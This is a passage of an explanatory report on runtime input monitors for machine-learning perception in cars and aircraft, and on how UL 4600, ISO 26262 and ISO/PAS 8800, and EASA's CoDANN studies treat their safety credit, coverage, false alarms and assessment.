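# Runtime input monitors as safety measures in ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and EASA's AI guidance

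## What runtime input monitors do and what counts as a safety mechanism

A runtime input monitor checks, while a car or aircraft is operating, whether a machine-learning component is likely to be reliable on its current inputs. If the check fails, the monitor raises an alarm and another part of the system reacts, for instance by slowing the vehicle or handing control to a person. Engineers add these monitors because a neural network produces an answer for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and often assigns high confidence to wrong answers.

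Three sets of documents now cover how developers may use these monitors. UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety of autonomous products. ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for AI in road vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance and proposed rules for machine learning in aviation. All three build on an older practice in safety engineering of giving a protective device credit for the dangerous failures that its developer can show it catches. This is hard to show for a monitor meant to recognise situations nobody foresaw.

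### A camera that looks for pedestrians

A car might have a forward-facing camera, a neural network that marks the pedestrians in each image, and an emergency braking function that acts on the network's output. If the network misses a person in the car's path, that is a hazardous error, meaning a wrong output that can lead to harm at the vehicle level. Missing someone on the far pavement while the car is stopped at a red light is a harmless error.

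Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, use nearly the same system to explain why older kinds of monitoring are inadequate. A traditional monitor on a mobile robot compares the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. In traffic, a simple laser signal cannot distinguish a pedestrian, who requires a full stop, from a moving car, which may require only gentle slowing. A monitor that stopped for every object would make the car useless. Raw pixel values don't help either, because nothing in them corresponds directly to "a collision is near". The monitor therefore has to attach to the neural network's inputs, internal values or outputs.

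The developer also has to define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is meant to work. For the pedestrian detector, the ODD might be city streets in daylight, with no more than light rain, at up to 50 km/h. Safety claims hold only inside the ODD. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw the ODD as a region within the whole world, containing a smaller, patchy region that the model has learned. For their example of a traffic-sign detector built for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD but outside the region the model has learned.

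The pedestrian detector is likewise limited by both its ODD and its training data. Night-time is outside its ODD, while a person in a carnival costume at noon is inside it but may resemble nothing in the training data. Developers may therefore need one monitor for leaving the ODD and another for unfamiliar inputs within it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tests the second kind and assumes that an ODD-exit monitor is already in place. This is a fairly large assumption. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a car can find its position by satellite but may need computer vision to judge light and fog, in which case the ODD check is also subject to machine-learning errors.

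### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data on which developers trained and tested the component. An OOD detector scores how unlike that data an input is. One design uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error serves as the score. Other designs measure how far the pedestrian detector's internal values for a new image lie from the clusters formed by its values for the training images.

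A monitor raises an alarm when its anomaly score crosses a threshold. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. Their networks sort small photographs into ten classes and give each class a probability. The anomaly score is one minus the highest probability. The system accepts an image if its score is below the threshold and rejects it otherwise.

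Henriksson and colleagues measured how many ordinary images a detector wrongly rejects when its threshold is set to reject 95 per cent of foreign ones. With one network and the detection method ODIN, the figure was 10 per cent when the foreign images were photographs of house numbers and 56 per cent when they were everyday photographs of other things. With a different network, all three methods tested had to reject more than 97 per cent of the ordinary images to catch pure random noise, because the noise scored as more familiar than real photographs. The detector's quality therefore depends heavily on which strange inputs it receives, and the developer cannot choose those.

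The National Academies explain that OOD detectors miss some unfamiliar inputs because a network learns only the features its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from known ones in a respect that never varied in the training data, the network may map both to the same internal representation. A detector that measures distance between representations cannot then tell them apart. Such a detector could fail to distinguish a pedestrian carrying a large sheet of glass from any other pedestrian. OOD detectors also do not flag ordinary images that the pedestrian detector gets wrong, because they check for unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong outputs.

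### Uncertainty estimates

An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how likely an output is to be wrong. It comes from the network rather than the raw image, but it is also used to decide whether to rely on the detector for a given input.

Uncertainty has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the training set may contain few people in wheelchairs, and adding more pictures of them would reduce the uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and remains however many similar pictures the developer collects. A pedestrian eighty metres away in rain may amount to a few smeared pixels, and no camera shows who is standing behind a parked van. The right response depends on the source. More training data will fill a gap in knowledge, but only later, at the developer's site. When the image itself is ambiguous, the National Academies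 recommend that the car slow down and move closer, which may let the vision system recognise the object.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, engineers can train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several networks. It runs the same image through one network many times, switching off a different random part each time, and measures the spread of the answers. If the pedestrian score varies by more than a set amount, the monitor raises an alarm. This threshold is meaningful only if the estimates are calibrated, so that, for example, 99 per cent of the outputs to which the network gives a probability of 0.99 are correct. Developers calibrate on data that they expect to resemble later operation, and the calibration is guaranteed only while operation does resemble that data.

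An uncertainty estimate misses mistakes that a network makes with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues warn against using a classifier's raw probabilities to estimate uncertainty, because they tend to be overconfident. They add that methods with provably accurate estimates are too slow for a moving car, and that the faster approximations either still take too much computing time or are not dependable enough for safety-critical use. Measuring disagreement between networks can also fail, because networks trained on the same data can share its gaps and agree on the wrong answer, which makes the estimated uncertainty low.

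### Anomaly and sensor-fault checks

The remaining family only checks whether the camera is delivering a sound image. It compares brightness, noise, sharpness and similar statistics with those of normal images, with a separate limit for each. According to Ferreira and colleagues, engineers have used such checks to find water droplets in driving images. The checks also work well on sensor defects and on changes in light and weather. Because they do not depend on the neural network, a separate safety team can build and test them.

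The simplicity of these checks also limits them. A sharp, well-lit picture of a person in a heavy winter coat will pass, even if the pedestrian detector was trained only on people in summer clothes. Comparing two sensors can also miss a disturbance that affects both in the same way. The vocabulary of the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), gives the example of two temperature sensors and a rule that treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both readings shift together, the difference stays below 5 °C and no fault is flagged. Two cameras behind the same fogged windscreen have the same problem. A deliberately altered input may also pass every check described so far.

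### False alarms and delay

All these monitors need an alarm threshold, and setting it trades safety against availability, the system's ability to carry out its mission. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) states the aim as increasing safety without reducing availability. If a camera delivers ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, a false-alarm rate of one image in a thousand means 36 false alarms an hour, and no driver will put up with a car that brakes needlessly every couple of minutes.

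The usual remedy is to wait until the alarm persists over several images, but this delays the response. At 50 km/h, waiting for five images in a row takes half a second, during which the vehicle travels about seven metres.

Functional safety strictly limits such delays. Köhler and Bertsche (2021), in *Cyclisation of Safety Diagnoses*, give the example of power steering. If the car can tolerate a loss of steering assistance for 100 milliseconds, the system must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that time. A measure that takes longer gets no credit for those faults, however many it eventually detects.

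### How functional safety gives credit

In ISO 26262, functional safety concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. The standard sorts safety requirements into four integrity levels, from A to D, the most stringent. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the standard is not a regulation, though manufacturers widely treat it as the reference.

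*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reviews ISO 26262's list of ways to detect software errors, which includes range checks, plausibility checks and an external monitoring facility, and finds that in general these can work as well for machine-learning components as for hand-written code. The standard therefore already has a place for a runtime monitor, but how much safety credit to give it is an open question.

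For hardware, the measure of credit is diagnostic coverage:

diagnostic coverage = detected dangerous failure rate ÷ total dangerous failure rate

ISO's own definition counts failures that the mechanism controls as well as those it detects. The hardware part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) has an annex on evaluating coverage, which is informative, meaning that it gives guidance and not requirements. The annex grades coverage for typical failures of common components as low (60 per cent), medium (90 per cent) or high (99 per cent), as the Chinese engineering blog post *汽车电子功能安全标准ISO26262解析(七)* summarises.

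The failure rate that remains is the original rate multiplied by one minus the coverage. Suppose the pedestrian detector makes a hazardous error once in 10,000 hours of driving:

- A monitor that catches 90 per cent of these errors leaves one in 100,000 hours, if the reaction succeeds every time.
- A monitor that catches 60 per cent leaves four in 100,000 hours.

Raising coverage by half, from 60 to 90 per cent, cuts the remaining danger to a quarter of its previous level. The car's reaction matters nearly as much as detection. If the car responds correctly to only nine alarms in ten, the monitor with 90 per cent coverage leaves 1.9 hazardous errors in 100,000 hours, almost twice the figure above. The formula does not count false alarms, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every image would have 100 per cent coverage.

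The calculation assumes that the failures met in service resemble those used to estimate the coverage. Suppose the monitor catches 98 per cent of errors caused by bad images and 50 per cent of errors caused by unusual clothing. If five in six errors in the test data come from bad images, its overall coverage is 90 per cent. If the two causes then become equally common, because winter arrives or the manufacturer starts selling in another country, the same monitor's coverage falls to 74 per cent. With the same total error rate, 2.6 hazardous errors now remain per 100,000 hours.

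Hardware engineers are fairly comfortable with this assumption because the ways a resistor fails are well known and change little. The assumption is much harder to justify for novel inputs. A developer can hold back some known examples of novel inputs, test the monitor on them and compute an error rate. But that error rate is valid only if the examples are representative of future novel inputs, and the National Academies say that nobody can test this before deployment.

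A more basic doubt is whether the formula applies at all. ISO defines diagnostic coverage for hardware elements, which fail at random and at an assumed constant rate. A neural network that misses a pedestrian has not broken down, and it will normally miss the same pedestrian again if given the same image. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) raised the question of whether engineers may treat misclassifications as hardware failures and, if so, whether the target values in ISO 26262 would apply. Coverage for a perception monitor is therefore an analogy. It is useful because the developer has to name a figure, but that figure lacks the decades of field data behind the hardware tables.

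A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm caused by the performance limits of a fault-free system, for example when an object detector misclassifies what the camera shows. *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (2020) assigns defective parts inside a sensor to ISO 26262 and limits on what a fault-free sensor can pick up to ISO 21448.

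### Safety mechanism or supporting measure

ISO 26262 uses "safety measure" as the broad term and "safety mechanism" for the technical functions within it. For input monitors, however, the distinction that matters is between monitors the safety argument depends on and monitors that merely help.

A safety mechanism is a technical function that the developer credits with detecting or controlling dangerous failures, so the safety argument fails without it. If the manufacturer claims one hazardous error in 100,000 hours, and the pedestrian detector alone achieves one in 10,000, the monitor must provide the entire tenfold reduction, and the developer needs evidence for its coverage, its speed and the reaction it triggers. A supporting measure adds confidence, but the developer claims no specific risk reduction from it. The same OOD detector would be a supporting measure if it only stored unfamiliar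 images for later retraining. This is worthwhile, and the National Academies consider such a loop of detection and retraining necessary for systems that keep encountering new things. But the pedestrian detector and any other protection in the car must then meet the target without the monitor.

The developer's claim, not the software alone, therefore determines which of the two a monitor is. An assessor, the independent person or authority who judges the argument and its evidence, decides whether to accept that claim. The three sets of documents differ on who the assessor is.

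| Documents | Publisher | Date | Kind of document | Binding force | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Underwriters Laboratories, now UL Standards & Engagement | First edition 2020, third edition 2023 | Standard for evaluating a safety case | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | An independent assessor, besides the developer's own checks |
| EASA's AI documents | European Union Aviation Safety Agency | 2020 to 2026 | Studies, concept papers and proposed rules | Guidance does not bind; the rules are proposals | The aviation authority, when it certifies a product |
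| ISO/PAS 8800 | International Organization for Standardization | December 2024 | Publicly available specification | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Assessors inside or outside the company; ISO does not assess products |

UL 4600 is about safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A publicly available specification (PAS) is a provisional document that ISO publishes early to meet a market need. According to Henriksson and colleagues, ISO must turn a PAS into a full standard within six years or withdraw it, which for ISO/PAS 8800 means by the end of 2030. Assessors have the most direct power in aviation, where an aircraft design cannot enter service without the authority's approval. A carmaker that follows ISO/PAS 8800 mostly answers to its own assessors and its customers, and perhaps to a court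 after an accident.

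## UL 4600, 2020 to 2023: monitors inside a safety case

UL 4600, the earliest of the three, was published in April 2020. The standard allows a developer to base a safety claim on a runtime monitor but does not require one, and it does not specify how many bad inputs a monitor must catch. The developer states what the monitor contributes and supplies the evidence, and assessors judge both.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the original proposal, and a panel of 31 experts from several countries approved the final text. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) presented the standard to mine-safety specialists for Edge Case Research. They explained that in a safety case, the claims define what "safe" means, the arguments give the developer's reasons for thinking the vehicle is safe, and the evidence supplies the data. A claim might be that a car stops safely if snow begins to fall. The argument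 would explain how the car recognises snow and stops, and the evidence would include test drives in snow.

UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The pedestrian detector described earlier therefore falls under it only if the car drives itself.

### Leaving a topic out

Each clause states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", which are topics for the safety case to address. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the standard grades each element as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Koopman told the magazine that the aim was to ensure developers "don't miss something that matters". The lists are not exhaustive, and in the third edition's scope text, UL (2023) expects design teams to add any other topics that matter for their vehicle and its ODD.

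Koopman explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that a developer may skip topics that do not apply to the vehicle, such as training data for a vehicle without machine learning. If a topic does apply but causes problems, the developer may exclude it from the ODD, but must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. In one of UL's examples, the ODD excludes unpaved roads without lane markings. Maps and geofencing keep the vehicle off such roads, but the safety case must also cover quickly identifying ordinary roads that have lost their markings during resurfacing.

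In another example, a developer excludes snow from the ODD, but the vehicle may still meet unforecast snow during a trip. The developer argues in the safety case that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow and, with evidence, that unforecast snow is so rare in that location that the extra risk from these stops is acceptable. Something must recognise the snow and trigger the stop, so the argument depends on an ODD monitor, although the example does not mention one.

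How good does that monitor have to be? The risk of harm on one trip is roughly:

risk = p × [d × s + (1 − d) × m] + (1 − p) × f × s

Here p is the chance of unforecast snow, d is the share of snowy trips on which the monitor detects the snow, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a trip without snow. A stop in the lane causes harm with probability s, and driving on through snow does so with probability m. Suppose s is one in 100,000 and m is one in 1,000. Two imaginary monitors then give these numbers of harmful events per billion trips:

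| Monitor | Snow on 1 trip in 10,000 | Snow on 1 trip in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 90% of snow, false alarm on 1 trip in 1,000 | 21 | 1,100 |
| Detects 99% of snow, false alarm on 1 trip in 100 | 102 | 298 |

The more sensitive monitor is about five times worse where snow is rare, because it causes so many needless stops, but almost four times better where snow is common. UL 4600 encourages this kind of calculation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points to prompt element 6.1.1.3.a, which highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle instead of accepting them one at a time. False alarms then count against a monitor, whereas the formula for diagnostic coverage leaves them out.

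### Perception, machine learning and unknown hazards

Section 6 of UL 4600 covers risk assessment. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the standard requires developers to identify and document hazards. For a monitor, the useful entries are the hazardous errors it should catch, because without them nobody can judge whether it caught enough.

The December 2019 voting draft of UL 4600, which UL (2019) released to the public, is nearly identical to the first edition. Its clauses 8.3 to 8.5 cover sensing, perception and machine learning. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), clause 8.4.1 requires a developer who claims that perception performs acceptably to report at least the false negative rate (objects the system missed) and the false positive rate (objects it reported that were not there). The developer may add "other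 relevant metrics" and has some freedom in how to provide the evidence.

Clause 8.4.1 concerns the perception system, but a monitor needs the same two numbers. Hodge and colleagues argue that a requirement for "a robust OOD detector" gives developers no measurable target, and that it should specify a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate. Such a requirement would have immediately exposed the false-alarm rates that Henriksson and colleagues measured. An uncertainty estimate also needs a calibration check, which fits among the other relevant metrics.

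The standard covers a broad range of unfamiliar inputs. UL gives the example of a car that is the first to enter a farm field used for overflow parking, with cows, hay bales and no lane markings. Another is a fire scene where a crowd has spilled into the road among hoses and burning debris. The vehicle need not provide full service in such places, but the developer has to consider them and argue that the risk is acceptable. A developer who relies on orderly, marked roads must say so in the safety case. The standard also covers misleading sensor data, biased training data and later changes in the objects and behaviour on the road. All three affect the monitor as well as the detector. For example, an OOD monitor fitted to photographs that include almost no wheelchair users may raise an alarm whenever one appears.

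Fratrik and Nneji list departures from the ODD among the abnormal conditions that the safety case covers. Some limits, such as a maximum speed or a map boundary, are easy to monitor. It is harder to say where light snow becomes heavy or a familiar scene becomes unfamiliar. The limits stated for a whole system also do not always match the limits of a model's data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) examines this mismatch for aircraft landing by camera. A developer who monitors only the ODD therefore leaves a gap in the argument for inputs such as a person in a carnival costume at noon, which can be within the ODD but outside the model's data.

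According to the software company Perforce, UL 4600's section on dependability covers fault detection and mitigation, and the standard also includes practices for "unknown unknowns" in safety arguments. The National Academies doubt whether the novel examples used in testing represent those that will come later. UL 4600 cannot remove this doubt, so it requires developers to keep checking the safety case after release, using the performance indicators discussed below.

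### Resting a claim on a monitor

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through an argument in which a monitor carries the main claim. It uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which large claims branch into smaller ones. The main claim is that the car responds properly when it leaves its ODD. Below it stand three others:

- The car correctly classifies each condition, for instance that the snowfall is heavy.
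- It compares those conditions with the permitted ones and recognises that it has left the ODD.
- It then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

If any of these is false, the main claim loses its support. A monitor in this position is a safety mechanism, whatever the developer calls it. UL 4600 allows the arrangement because it lets the developer choose the technology and the form of the argument.

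UL 4600 does restrict the reaction that follows the alarm, because credit for a human who drives, supervises or takes over is outside its scope. Suppose a car promises its driver ten seconds' warning before a handover. An assessor can use UL 4600 to check that the driver always gets the full ten seconds and that the brake pedal then works, but not whether ten seconds is long enough for a person to take over safely. A monitor that only alerts the driver therefore earns no credit for what the driver does next. The reaction earns credit only if the vehicle reaches safety by itself.

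The standard covers defects in any of the vehicle's hardware and software, so failures of the monitor are in scope too. They are hard to notice because a failed monitor raises no alarm, and neither does a working one when it detects no problem. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of the pedestrian detector's hazardous errors when it works, but is out of action for 5 per cent of driving time without anyone knowing. It then catches 85.5 per cent overall, and the errors it misses rise from 1 to 1.45 per 100,000 hours. One remedy is to feed the monitor a deliberately unfamiliar image at intervals and confirm that it raises the alarm.

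A credited monitor also has to be independent of the component it watches. If both run on the same computer, a fault in the detector could take memory or processing time from the monitor. Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) found that this separation complicates the design when the monitor is safety-critical and the machine-learning model is not. One objected to moving safety "from the model to the monitor" and thought that the two together should provide it.

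UL 4600 allows either allocation. It also accepts different standards for different subsystems, so a developer could build the monitor's software to ISO 26262 and support the neural network with another kind of argument. Separate software alone does not make the monitor independent, because a monitor that shares the detector's camera or training images can fail on the same image as the detector. A developer who multiplies the two failure rates in the safety case needs evidence that the failures are independent.

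### A simple checker around a complex component

Engineers often address doubts about neural networks with a doer/checker architecture, in which a checker can overrule a complex doer that nobody fully trusts. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes this as surrounding the unsafe component with low-level monitors and controllers, or "safety nets", that detect and limit its dangerous behaviour. The architecture is attractive in a safety case because most of the burden of proof moves to the checker, which is simple enough to verify thoroughly.

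Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for such arguments with funding from the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl. They cite UL 4600 as a leading example of standards that set outcomes and leave open how to demonstrate them. Their safety monitor template has recovery actions and three guards, which cover the environment, health and behaviour. For the pedestrian detector, the environmental guard might check light and weather, the health guard might check the camera and computer, and the behaviour guard might check whether the detector's output is plausible. For example, a pedestrian should not vanish between one image and the next.

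In Adelard's notation, a step that divides a claim into smaller ones needs a "side claim" to justify the division. Here the side claim is that the three guards together are enough, and this is the hardest part to defend. The person in costume, in good light and in front of a properly working camera, can pass all three guards if the detector consistently detects nothing.

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore include the doubts in the argument as "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a recorded drive in which the guard ignored thick fog. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, as when all the test images came from one city. The developer has to answer each defeater with new claims and evidence or accept lower confidence. The consultancy held two workshops at which defence staff and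 outside experts searched for defeaters. This is probably a better way to find them than asking the engineers who designed the monitor.

Checkers work better for planning and control than for perception. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, note that formal methods have succeeded with tasks such as obstacle avoidance, where engineers can specify correct behaviour exactly. Correct perception is harder to specify because the physical environment is hard to model. A simple checker can verify that a planned path stays two metres from every pedestrian on a list, but not that the list includes every pedestrian present.

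Their own monitor compares the outputs of several perception modules, for example a laser-based obstacle detector, a camera-based one and the function that merges their outputs. They count an out-of-distribution image as a failure mode of the camera module, even though its code has run without error. The monitor can identify more faults when the system has more redundancy. If two modules disagree, at least one is wrong, but it may take a third module's output to show which. In simulator tests with Baidu's Apollo driving software, the monitor typically ran in under five milliseconds and, in realistic accident scenarios, gave enough warning to stop the car.

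That is useful evidence for a safety case, and more specific than a general argument from redundancy. The developer would still have to argue that the simulated failures resemble real ones, since UL 4600 also covers errors in simulation models.

### Evidence before and after release

Real errors provide stronger evidence but are scarce. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a monitor catches at least 90 per cent of the detector's hazardous errors. If the monitor misses none, the developer needs 29 errors, because a monitor that caught exactly 90 per cent would catch all 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent. At one hazardous error per 10,000 hours of driving, that takes about 290,000 hours. Showing at least 99 per cent takes 299 errors and about three million hours. Both estimates assume that the errors are independent and that test conditions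 match those in service.

Few developers can collect that much before release, but a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive eight hours a day would cover the 290,000 hours in about five weeks and the three million in about a year. UL 4600 therefore treats the safety case as something to keep testing in service, with safety performance indicators (SPIs). Fratrik and Nneji tie them to three questions, each of which has a counterpart for monitors:

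- Is the vehicle's behaviour safe? The developer could count close encounters with pedestrians in which the monitor raised no alarm.
- Are the assumptions in the safety case true? In the snow example, the developer would track how often unforecast snow actually falls.
- Do the field data look as expected? If testing produced two unfamiliar images an hour and the fleet reports twenty, either the world or the monitor has changed.

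Unlike an ordinary performance statistic, an SPI is linked to a particular claim. In its ODD example, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* proposes the false negative rate of snowfall detection as an indicator for the claim that the car classifies snowfall correctly. If the car misses heavy snow too often, the remaining risk may be higher than the safety case states.

That rate is hard to obtain because the monitor's own log doesn't show what it missed. A monitor that misses every snowfall, for example, records no snow. The developer needs an outside record, perhaps from weather stations or from people who review a random sample of images. Unfamiliar objects also require an outside record, but they have no equivalent of weather station data, and reviewers may have to look at a great many images of ordinary streets to find one such object.

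When an indicator goes out of range, the developer has to find the root cause, which may lie in testing, operations, procedures or training data. The developer may then change the vehicle, or revise the safety case or the estimate of risk. For example, a developer who claimed 99 per cent detection but finds only 90 per cent in service could improve the monitor, or instead withdraw the cars from places where snow is likely.

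A monitor can be useful even when no claim in the safety case depends on it. For example, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that only logs unusual images can supply data for a safety performance indicator (SPI).

### What the assessor checks

UL 4600 requires a self-assessment, in which the development team examines its own safety case, followed by an independent assessment. In the first edition, according to Koopman's FAQ, the independent assessor mainly audited completeness and traceability, while the substantive technical review belonged to the self-assessment. The independent audit could therefore confirm that the claim about the monitor led to a test report, but it was mostly up to the developer's own experts to judge whether the tests were adequate.

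Under the second edition, of March 2022, the independent assessor now examines the technical substance as well as the form, according to Koopman's announcement (2022). For a monitor, this includes the choice of foreign test images, the threshold, the delay and the independence of the checker. The assessor may still work for the same company, at arm's length from the development team. An early account of the approach behind the standard had called for an external assessment process, partly for transparency, but the published standard lets the company decide whether to use an outside assessor.

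The same edition revised the requirements for safety cases, risk assessment, sensors and object tracking, and added a requirement (7.3.1.2) about letting occupants out safely on demand. The list of changes in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) does not name runtime monitors, though the revised sensor and tracking requirements concern data that many monitors use. The third edition followed in March 2023 and added autonomous trucks, mainly through trucking examples, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute still listed the 2023 text as the most recent.

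Members of the development team cannot act as the independent assessor of their own work. An assessor can reject an argument that needs a monitor but lacks one, or that relies on a monitor more than the evidence supports. However, the assessor cannot require an OOD detector or any other particular device for conformance, because the standard mandates no technology.

### The missing pass marks

UL 4600 can be criticised for leaving the adequacy of a monitor to judgement. The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the first edition that the standard has no performance criteria, no pass/fail criteria for safety and no benchmarks for road tests. The definitions strengthen the criticism, because whoever writes the safety case has to decide what "safe" means and then argue that the vehicle achieves it. According to Koopman and Widen, "safe" means that the vehicle's remaining risk is acceptable as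 defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in that same safety case. UL treats how much risk society should accept as a question outside the standard.

Two companies could therefore fit the same monitor, one claiming 90 per cent detection in its safety case and the other 99 per cent, and both would conform if each assessor found the evidence convincing. A company could also choose a risk target so lenient that even a poor monitor would be good enough.

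Defenders of UL 4600 see its flexibility as a strength. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, UL described machine learning as a "unique challenge" to product safety and certification, and presented UL 4600's approach as a recognition of that challenge. Koopman argues that a standard that requires no specific design does not lock in outdated technology. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said that nobody can simply design a vehicle to UL 4600. He valued the standard because it forces a company to structure its safety argument and stand honestly behind its main claim.

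The two snow monitors support the defenders on one point, because a universal rule that monitors must detect 99 per cent of snow would have forced the town where snow is rare to use the worse monitor. The right figure depends on where the vehicle drives, how it reacts to an alarm and the consequences of a false alarm, so no committee can set it in advance for every vehicle.

But that is an argument against a single threshold for all monitors. The critics could instead ask for a standard that requires every developer to state and publish the monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Clause 8.4.1 already requires developers to state both rates for perception, but not to publish them or meet a set value. Other standards may supply the missing risk targets. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083, which contributes risk criteria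 and validation metrics for automated driving.

UL 4600 is weaker on publication, since it does not require the developer to show the safety case to the public or to any third party. The assessment report describes how far the developer has conformed to the standard's requirements but omits the contents of the safety case. A city deciding whether to admit a fleet could not learn from the report how often the cars' monitors miss a pedestrian.

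## EASA's neural network studies and first concept paper, 2020 and 2021

Under UL 4600, a developer chooses the safety argument and an assessor judges it. For aircraft software, authorities also examine how engineers produced the code. The engineers derive the code from written requirements and test it against them. The rigour required depends on the development assurance level, which runs down from A for the most critical items. A neural network does not fit this method because its behaviour comes from training data and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

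EASA therefore needed another kind of evidence. In July 2019 it began a joint study with Daedalean, which EASA describes as a Zurich start-up, founded in 2016, working on a fully autonomous autopilot. Their first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), appeared in March 2020 and used camera-based landing guidance as its example. A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, examined a camera system for detecting other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) presents its results. The 2024 version is a reissue with an extra appendix.

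Daedalean was an interested party because the traffic detector was its own product. Its staff wrote the second report with EASA's staff, and the public version omits several parts for confidentiality. The announcement in AVweb, *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), described the work as "opening the door to the certification" of the first machine-learning systems that assist pilots, but the report's disclaimer says that nobody should take it as binding advice or expect a future approval because of it.

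The first report's main proposal was "learning assurance", a development process for trained components. Engineers specify and collect the data, train a model, evaluate it on test data held out from training, and transfer it to the aircraft's computer, where they verify it again. They also check separately that they used the data correctly throughout. The process is meant to provide a statistical guarantee of the network's performance on new images.

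### What the guarantee assumes

In simplified notation, the guarantee is:

E[m(f(x), f̂(x))] < E_in + ε

Here x is an image, f(x) the correct answer, f̂(x) the network's answer and m a measure of the error between them. The left side is the average error over all the images the network could receive in operation. E_in is the average error measured during development, and ε, an allowance for unseen images, shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows. If a network misses 2 per cent of aircraft in the development data and ε is one percentage point, it should miss fewer than 3 per cent on average in flight.

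The guarantee holds only if the development images and the flight images are independent samples from the same distribution. If Daedalean tested its detector over green fields in summer and a pilot then flew over snow, the 3 per cent figure would no longer apply, however good the tests were. The network might still perform well over snow, but the tests would not guarantee it.

In the CoDANN argument, the error rate itself depends on a runtime monitor checking that flight inputs belong to the tested distribution. The monitor in the car caught some of the pedestrian detector's errors, and a developer could leave it out and accept a higher error rate.

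### Checking whether images belong

Cima and colleagues concede that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a statistical test that can flag an in-distribution input or miss an OOD one, and that no method gives a definite answer. Images make detection harder because many statistical methods work poorly with so many dimensions. Each colour tile the traffic detector receives is 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers.

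The usual remedy is to reduce each image to a few numbers and compare those. The simplest choice is a list of explicit operating parameters such as altitude and time of day. Other measures, such as brightness, contrast and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), describe the image itself. If the distribution of these numbers in flight differs from that in the development data, the images differ, but images can also differ when the numbers match. For example, photographs of a snowfield and of a bright cloud layer might match in altitude, time and brightness and still be quite different inputs to the network.

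Correcting an image doesn't solve the problem either. Software can brighten a dark picture to a normal level, but the picture may still contain less information than one taken in good light. It would then be abnormal in a way that perhaps nobody is measuring.

An autoencoder can capture more than a hand-written list, and engineers can test how accurately it rebuilds images. However, it is harder to say what its compressed numbers mean or how they should be distributed. The hand-written list is easy to explain but depends on what its designers think matters.

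The first CoDANN report left the choice of technique open by defining a "distribution discriminator". This is any function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. It has to meet two requirements:

- It returns a high probability for data sets that do come from that distribution.
- It returns a low probability for data sets that do not.

Engineers can test both requirements without labelling the images, which saves work. The second is more difficult because the developer must choose the foreign data, and the National Academies' doubt about novel test examples applies to that choice.

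A monitor that scores one image at a time can also miss a change in distribution during a flight, because a distribution is a property of many images. If 5 per cent of the development images show snow, such a monitor would raise no alarm during an hour in which every image shows snow. The images from that hour would not match the tested distribution, and their average error could be well above the guaranteed figure.

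### Whether a monitor can lower the network's assurance level

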